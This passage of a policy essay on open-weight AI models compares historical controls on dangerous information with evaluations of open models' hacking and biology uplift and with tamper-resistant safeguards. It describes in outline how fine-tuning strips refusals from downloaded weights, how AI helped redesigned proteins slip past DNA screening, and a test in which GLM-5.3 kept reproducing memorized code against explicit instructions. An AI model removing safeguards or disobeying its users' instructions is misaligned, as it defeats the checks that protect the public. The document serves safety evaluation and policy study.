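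The board then reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which he did under protest. Both papers were in print by the end of June. Supporters of publication expected them to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics doubted that officials could act on such warnings in time. Nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper.

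The board had also come to the problem very late, after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The US government's next measures therefore applied earlier in the research process. From March 2012 it required agencies to review certain kinds of risky research they funded, and in 2014 it paused funding for some experiments.

Another control applies after publication. A person who has read a paper about a virus still needs the biological material, and many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. In 2009 a group of these companies agreed to check orders against a database of dangerous organisms and to check who their customers were. The US government issued guidance on such screening in 2010, before the H5N1 dispute, and screening has since become one of the main proposals for limiting what people can do with published biology. It has gaps,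 because not every company screens and some laboratories have machines that make DNA. In 2024 the White House drew up rules that would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but the president ordered them revised in May 2025.

Screening also gave researchers a chance to handle a dangerous finding better than they had in 2011. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software missed some of them. Before publishing, they told the software's suppliers and helped to improve it. A separate organisation keeps the sensitive details and decides who may see them, the kind of arrangement that nobody could set up in time for the H5N1 papers.

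### Nuclear weapons

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to secret documents. The US government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped the magazine from publishing the article. Warren accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would harm free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. Supporters of restricting AI models make much the same argument about mistakes that nobody can undo.

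The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher working for the defence found a report containing similar secrets on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November. No one is known to have used it to build a bomb.

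Designing an ordinary atomic bomb had been feasible even earlier. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and they produced a credible design within three years.

Building a nuclear bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium as well as information, and governments have concentrated on controlling these materials. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert material from power stations, and exporters need permission to sell equipment that could enrich uranium. Libya got drawings for a bomb and parts for enrichment machines from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more of the parts. Libya gave up its programme that year without having made enough material for a bomb.

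Controls on materials did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but each needed the resources of a state and many years of work. No terrorist group is known to have built one. Morland's article could do little harm because a reader who fully understood it would still have lacked the fissile material for a bomb.

### What stays scarce once the information is public

| Technology | What a user needs besides the published information | What the authorities can still control |
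|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | An ordinary computer | Almost nothing |
| Software vulnerabilities | A target that nobody has patched | How quickly owners install patches |
| Diesel tampering | A truck and a device to defeat its controls | The companies that sell the devices |
| Dangerous pathogens | A laboratory, biological material and practical skill | DNA orders, laboratories and research funding |
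| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | The material and the equipment for making it |
| Open-weight AI models | Enough chips to run the model, and whatever else the misuse requires | The supply of large numbers of chips, and some materials for particular misuses |

Training a leading AI model is somewhat like making material for a nuclear bomb. It takes a great deal of money and many specialised chips, which few companies can make, so a government has some chance of finding out who is doing it. Someone who reads a published training method still needs the chips, just as someone with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium. But the weights are what the chips produce, so publishing them is closer to giving away the uranium, and people can copy them for almost nothing. Lessig's nuclear comparison is right to that extent.

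Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and people can rent a server big enough for the largest models by the hour. Controlling chips therefore does little to stop someone who needs one copy of a model for one break-in. It does more against someone who needs thousands of copies, such as a state that wants to search all of a rival's software for flaws, and it could slow an escaped AI that was trying to spread. Chip controls will become less effective even in these cases if, as Toner expects, each level of performance keeps getting cheaper.

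For some kinds of misuse, a terrorist with a capable model still needs scarce physical inputs, such as a laboratory and biological material, so screening DNA orders helps whichever model the terrorist has, including one that is already public. That is a strong reason to fund screening whatever governments decide about open weights. But a model that explains laboratory work to a beginner could make practical skill less scarce, and Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI could help an order get past the screening. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring for biology, because AI cannot reduce the amount of uranium that a bomb needs.

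Hacking requires no scarce materials. An attacker with a model can reach targets anywhere over the internet, so the only input defenders can restrict is the supply of unpatched systems. Coordinated disclosure looks most promising as a precedent here, because a developer could give defenders a head start before publishing a model's weights. But a vulnerability loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has patched it, whereas a model can be used to find new ones. Even if defenders patched every flaw they found in three months, an attacker could use the same model to find others a year later.

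People who want open weights cite the fight over cryptography more than any of the other cases. Encryption programs and model weights are both files that people can copy across a border in minutes, and millions of honest people have uses for them. But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. A criminal with perfect encryption still has to commit the crime some other way, while a capable model can carry out part of it. The reasoning in *Bernstein* is also hard to apply to weights, because the judges protected source code on the grounds that programmers write it for other people to read, and nobody can read a model's weights that way.

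The short export-grade keys may be the more useful lesson from the 1990s. A government worried about hacking might let companies publish only models that are bad at finding security holes. People would then write software with those models, and some of it would contain holes that a better model would have caught. As with the short keys, the restriction could leave weaknesses in ordinary systems for years after people had forgotten the reason for it.

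The rules for diesel engines offer a model for regulation that leaves owners free to repair what they have and punishes those who sell ways to remove safeguards. The EPA enforced these rules using sales records. Those records existed because sellers locked each copy of their software to a single vehicle so that every customer had to pay. People usually give modified AI models away, and a free download need not leave a record of who has it. The rules also depend on each truck having a certified configuration that a mechanic can restore. If a hospital fine-tunes an assistant on kidney cases and the model becomes slightly more willing to discuss poisons, no official standard exists for deciding whether the hospital has repaired the model or tampered with it. A regulator could write one, perhaps a set of requests that any modified model must still refuse, but could not test a copy on a private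 laptop.

### How the choice of cases tilts the lesson

Earlier technologies can be used to support almost any policy, depending on which precedents one chooses. Restrictions on cryptography failed and damaged security, and the technology now protects nearly everyone who uses the internet. But controls on nuclear materials have helped keep the most destructive weapon from terrorists for eighty years.

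The five cases are also a biased sample. They became famous because people fought over information that then got out. Secrets that were kept usually led to no lawsuit and attracted no historian, so a list of well-known disputes will exaggerate how often secrecy fails. The historical record also cannot include a catastrophe that left nobody to write it down.

How a case looks also depends on when it is judged. In 2014 the export-grade keys looked like a harmless leftover of an old policy, but a year later they turned out to leave thousands of popular websites open to attack. The H5N1 papers have been public for fourteen years without a known disaster. If they had added a 1% risk of a deliberate or accidental outbreak each year, there would still have been an 87% chance of no outbreak in that time. Even with a 5% yearly risk, the chance would have been about even. The quiet years therefore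 show only that the risk was not enormous, and a much smaller risk could still be unacceptable. If such an outbreak killed as many people as Covid did, a 1% yearly risk would mean about 300,000 expected deaths a year.

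## Tests of how much open models help attackers

Researchers can use controlled tests to find out directly whether a model can do a particular task, or whether people do it better with the model than without. Zhang describes three methods: automated tests that score a model on set tasks, sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from it, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Most of the evidence on hacking comes from automated tests, and it is fairly alarming. The most informative evidence on biology comes from uplift trials, and the one trial that put beginners in a real laboratory found little effect.

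### The capability gap in hacking

The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. To measure it, an evaluator gives an open model the same tasks as several older closed models, finds the closed model with the most similar score, and counts the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a comparison for hacking in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

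AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a cipher. Someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require ten years' experience or more. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

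AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck lacked the hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. Using both kinds of test, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

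The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, and it did worse on this network than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been among the best models at hacking in its time.

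The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results with different tests. It combines the results using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, much as examiners do to compare candidates who sat different papers. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated the model equal to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall.

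| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
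| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

### How much can change in four months

An open model can be only a few months behind the leading models and still be far weaker if hacking ability jumped in those months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged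 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it for any.

AISI had warned that its four-to-seven-month figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. Within weeks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, had largely repeated it. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

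Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which counted only complete exploits on ExploitBench. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Even if every attempt were independent, two equally good models could easily differ by four or five percentage points by chance, so the test cannot rank these two. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts were repeated tries at the same few dozen flaws in a single program.

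Anthropic also used a private test of 100 tasks, on which GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Mythos Preview six. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Four successes are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that people can now download a model with an ability that the previous open models did not display.

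Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos Preview, a leading closed model, is consistent with CAISI's finding that it is four months behind closed models. Mythos Preview was four months old when GLM-5.3 appeared, and closed models had improved in the meantime. Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, which Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, put GLM-5.3 behind two newer closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

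For public access, though, the usual way of measuring the gap may be too reassuring. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to vetted defenders, and the evaluators tested American models with outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off, so the public could not get the versions being compared. In the spring, no one would supply this ability to the public without conditions, but by September anyone with enough computing power could have it. The gap between the best models in the world shows how long vetted defenders had to prepare, about four months in this case, but not how much the release added for everyone else.

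Newer results suggest that open models are still improving. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related material from the training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without such measures, but still did better than its predecessor. This internal test is weak evidence of how the model compares with GLM-5.3 or closed models.

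### Whose tests to believe

Anthropic benefits commercially from a finding that a free competitor is dangerous, but Z.ai also gains if its model looks formidable. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe the launch of GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos. Z.ai advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies disagree about who should have such a model, but both have a reason to exaggerate what it can do, so their agreement about its abilities is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is.

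CAISI's political incentives are different, and might tempt it to find Chinese models weak as well as unsafe. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it tested DeepSeek's in 2025, NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is only four months behind runs against those incentives, which makes it the most persuasive single estimate. Its criticisms of Chinese safeguards call for more caution, because they are what it might be tempted to find.

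Developers' own comparisons are the least trustworthy. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, so that no developer could have trained on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Even a careful evaluator's margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, plus or minus 0.9, but two weeks later its joint assessment with AISI gave the same model 24.4% on the same benchmark. Three points hardly matter when comparing GLM-5.2 with the leaders, which score 76%, but a difference that small between two models would be meaningless. Easy tests cause a worse problem. The research group Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar at first partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests then in use. Harder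 tests later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. An open model may likewise appear to have caught up only because the tests are too easy to reveal the remaining gap.

### What a simulated network leaves out

Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times out of ten. Because Kimi K3 had only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network.

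An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, repeated failures would give a security team plenty of warning. The simulation has no security team or defensive software and does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers made sure that a route to the target existed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an attack on a bank would go, but it may be much better evidence for a hospital or small water company with no security staff to notice the failed attempts.

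The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*), although the two sets were not identical.

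Irregular also found a fault in a common way of testing, which is to plant flaws in open-source programs and ask a model to find them. When it tested GLM-5.3 this way, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can look for whatever has changed. This doesn't work on an undiscovered flaw, which has been in the program all along, so tests with planted flaws may overstate how well a model would do against real software. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced remembered code when Irregular explicitly told it not to, which is a concern for defenders who want to use it on their own systems.

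Other features of the tests make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not try to maximize their performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated the best they can do. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, though people can remove these from downloaded copies. An attacker might also fine-tune the model for a particular aim or build better tools around it.

Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 under more realistic conditions, on software that people actually use. In one session, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit over about a day, with less than an hour of human attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two flaws that were already public, which took eight hours, $20.40 and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. The people involved knew which software to try and could tell whether the result worked.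 Nobody gave the same task to amateurs, or to experts without the model, so although the sessions show what a skilled person can delegate, it remains unclear how much the model helps someone unskilled.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Researchers studying biological misuse have run such trials, and the results depend heavily on whether participants had to write something or make something.

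The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and others, poses practical problems that come up in a virus laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Judging by these scores, a beginner might get better advice from o3 than from most experts, though the test measured answers to questions rather than laboratory work.

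The research organisation Active Site tested whether such advice helps in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet and the other could also use leading AI models. The participants did a series of physical laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code.

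Very few people completed the core sequence. About four did in the group with AI (5.2%) and about five in the group without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this could plausibly be chance (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

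This is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, though it is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. With four successes against five, a rough calculation puts the ratio between the two completion rates anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have made completion much less likely or nearly three times as likely.

Small improvements can also compound over a long process. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of success at each of five independent steps, and so about a 3% chance of completing all five. If AI multiplies the chance at each step by 1.4, to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 17%, more than five times as high. Active Site's completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but a trial with only nine successes could easily have missed it.

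AI helps a lot with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. In a much smaller trial from 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans scored about 25% on average when people had only the internet and about 63% when they also had Claude Opus 4. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the margins of error were about 13 points either way.

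The difference arises partly because a written question already contains the relevant facts. At a laboratory bench, a beginner has to notice that something looks wrong, work out which detail matters, describe it to the model, and then carry out the advice without having practised the techniques. In the computer-based study, the models often scored higher alone than the beginners who were using them, so the beginners were evidently not making full use of the models' help even when no lab work was involved.

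The models in Active Site's trial are now about 18 months old. Open models have overtaken that generation in general ability, since GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from December 2025. If poor manual skills and badly worded questions held the participants back, a better model might not change much. But it might also prompt users with better questions or explain a technique more clearly. Only another laboratory trial could settle this, and such a trial takes months, so its models will also be out of date by the time it ends.

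The biology trials also compared AI with no AI, whereas the dispute over weights is about how open models compare with closed ones. CAISI came closest to testing this. It found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This is a better test of an open release than examining the model as published, because attackers can modify the published model.

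Even after this training, the model did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. Zhang notes that on one biology test, which covered practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release would add at most slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and it published the weights.

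Like other arguments from marginal risk, the comparison with existing open models depends on a shifting baseline. The term "worst-case" is also too strong, because OpenAI tested only what its own staff could achieve with the methods and data of mid-2025. They were probably better at fine-tuning than most criminals, but the weights will stay in circulation while methods improve. The assessment also tested only the model, so it could not show whether beginners would do any better in a laboratory. Active Site's results suggest that they would have gained less than the scores imply.

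### From what a model can do to how much harm follows

The expected harm from a release depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Controlled tests provide some evidence about the success rate, but even better tests would not show how many people will attempt an attack, which Greenblatt's estimate of deaths depends on.

The chance of success depends on who is attacking, but evaluators often describe the attacker vaguely. Zhang wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time before they run a test. The gap between Anthropic's sessions and Active Site's trial shows why this matters. A professional with 20 minutes and a beginner with a whole summer are both plausible attackers, but a result for one is very weak evidence about the other.

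Success in a test is also better evidence than failure. A working exploit from GLM-5.3 proves that the model can produce one, but when a model fails, the evaluator may have set it up badly, or someone may improve it after release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights have the most need to rule out such risks.

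The largest gap in the evidence is how much defenders gain. Fasano and colleagues write that the vetted users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and Z.ai claims more than 2,400 for its GLM models. Neither figure measures how many of those flaws were fixed. In the simple model of attack and defence, the tests help to estimate the losses that new attackers would add, but they provide almost no measure of the share that defenders would prevent.

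Researchers could measure how much open models help defenders with a trial much like the one they ran with beginners in the laboratory. They could give an open model to some hospitals and water companies, chosen at random, and not to others. Six months later, professional testers would try to break into the computer systems of both groups. If the group with the model was no harder to break into, the claim that open weights protect small organisations would look weak, even if the model could find many flaws.

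## Tests of safeguards that remain after release

If a developer could keep a model's most dangerous abilities out of its weights, people could study and repair the published model without gaining those abilities. Trained refusals and outer filters do not achieve this, because anyone who holds the weights can easily remove these safeguards. A lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights and withstand the most skilled person who wants to remove it, because that person can post the modified copy for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards already circulate.

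### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers try to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot remove their safeguards. One method is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the model until its refusals survive them. Developers of such methods often report that a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights. But Casper and colleagues find that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

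Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran the broadest of these outside tests. They took 21 open models with up to about 8 billion weights, five of them trained to resist modification, and tried nine kinds of modification on each, with 40 settings for every kind. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (specific and convincing help). They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a badly damaged model may comply with every request without giving a criminal any useful help.

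All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective modification. The defence that helped most lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none held against a full-strength attack. Against a much weaker attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help a hospital whose fine-tuning data happens to contain a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who meant to remove the safeguards.

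### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a modification can expose it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data that left out certain biology material.

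Their filter began with a list of terms that an AI model had drawn from some 24,000 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. A gentler version used a small AI classifier in the final stage of training to identify and keep harmless documents among those the list had flagged, which roughly halved the number removed at that stage. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

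The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone could get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers discarded questions that other AI models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a second version of the test that did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge seemed unharmed.

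O'Brien and colleagues also report that the filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times as well as the best models with safeguards added later. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of material that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge, so a hospital could adapt such a model without accidentally undoing the filter.

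The barrier to attackers is low in absolute terms. The hostile fine-tuning used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing if the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The material that O'Brien and colleagues used was only a harmless stand-in, yet it cost over $200,000 to produce, together with its test questions. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

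Some specialised biology models lack even this protection, because the data left out of their training is public. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, excluded data on many viruses. To test the effect of such omissions, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, with and without viral proteins. The models had up to 3 billion weights. When predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones, while on other proteins they did almost as well. But retraining even the largest model on the omitted sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80.

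The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The models also learned little about one family of viruses from data on others. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models, which would make the data a scarce input, somewhat like enriched uranium. That can work for unpublished data, but it is unlikely to work for sequences that laboratories around the world already hold.

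Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about it. A further safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but it failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that anyone who can find the right papers could read them without a model. This is less reassuring if the model can search for papers, read hundreds of them and combine the results. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much a lack of dangerous knowledge hinders a model with a search tool on realistic tasks. It may still be a handicap, since human experts search their own field better than novices do.

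### Putting risky knowledge in a removable part

A developer who filters out virology has no version to offer vaccine researchers, and training a second model for them would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both versions from one training run. The research company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic. It goes as follows:

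1. Before training, the developer adds a small module of extra weights to every layer of the model for each risky subject.
2. When the model trains on virology text, the computer always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time. Most of what is specific to virology then ends up in the module.
3. When the model trains on ordinary text, the computer adjusts the general weights, occasionally with one of the modules switched on, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.
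4. The developer deletes the virology module from any copy meant for people who should not have it.

The main test used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Producing five versions of the model took one training run with modules and five with filtering.

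The method did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. Without its modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, so the removal was far from complete. The figure for filtering was 85%, because the general data still contained unlabelled virology papers.

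In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei cited this research as a reason to think that open models might become safer, but the research is at an early stage. The largest model had 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The test of hostile fine-tuning by Roland and colleagues was also mild, using about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the number O'Brien and colleagues used.

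As the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind complete models of the same size, but they still got better at virology. How much a model could help a terrorist depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with an unreleased version. A large future model without its virology module could know more virology than a smaller complete model does now.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

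Filtering works best on knowledge that consists of particular facts and comes from a small share of the training documents, such as parts of virology. A model is unlikely to work out how a certain virus infects cells from unrelated text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Removing toxic text, for instance, has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help a criminal, needs no precise knowledge. A model trained on data filtered for biology may therefore still try to help a bioterrorist, but do it badly.

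Hacking is mostly a skill, and much of that skill is everyday programming. Someone who can follow a program closely enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Even if a developer deleted every hacking manual from the training data, the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs fail. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's hacking abilities as "emergent" in the title of its announcement, according to the bibliography of Tse and colleagues. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed good at hacking even though Moonshot had filtered its training data.

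The modular research included cybersecurity, but it measured how well a model predicts the text of cybersecurity papers. A model could do badly at that and still find a flaw in a program, because its general weights were trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence in computer security as an open question.

### What legitimate users lose

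Removing dual-use knowledge from a model also takes it away from honest users, such as the vaccine researchers mentioned in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. If a hospital downloads a filtered model, the model may answer questions about infectious diseases poorly, and the hospital may not notice until a doctor relies on a wrong answer.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did no harm to general knowledge, but their test doesn't show how it affected knowledge of virology or medical genetics. They tested the models on school and college biology and left out those two subjects because they overlapped too much with the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, try to reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens, since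 a few unwanted words often appear in an otherwise useful document.

The hospital could give the model current medical papers to read, or fine-tune it on the missing subject. But an attacker would take the same steps, so any safeguard that prevents them also prevents the hospital from filling the gap. Modules offer a better compromise, because a developer could publish the general model without the module and run the complete model as a service for vetted laboratories, a form of trusted access. A hospital that must keep patient records in-house would need its own copy of the module, which somebody could leak.

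For hacking, the loss would reach every programmer who relies on a model to catch security holes.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues set out 16 technical problems in making open-weight models safer, in five groups.

| Stage | What researchers do not yet know |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter accurately across languages, images and very large datasets; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless material |
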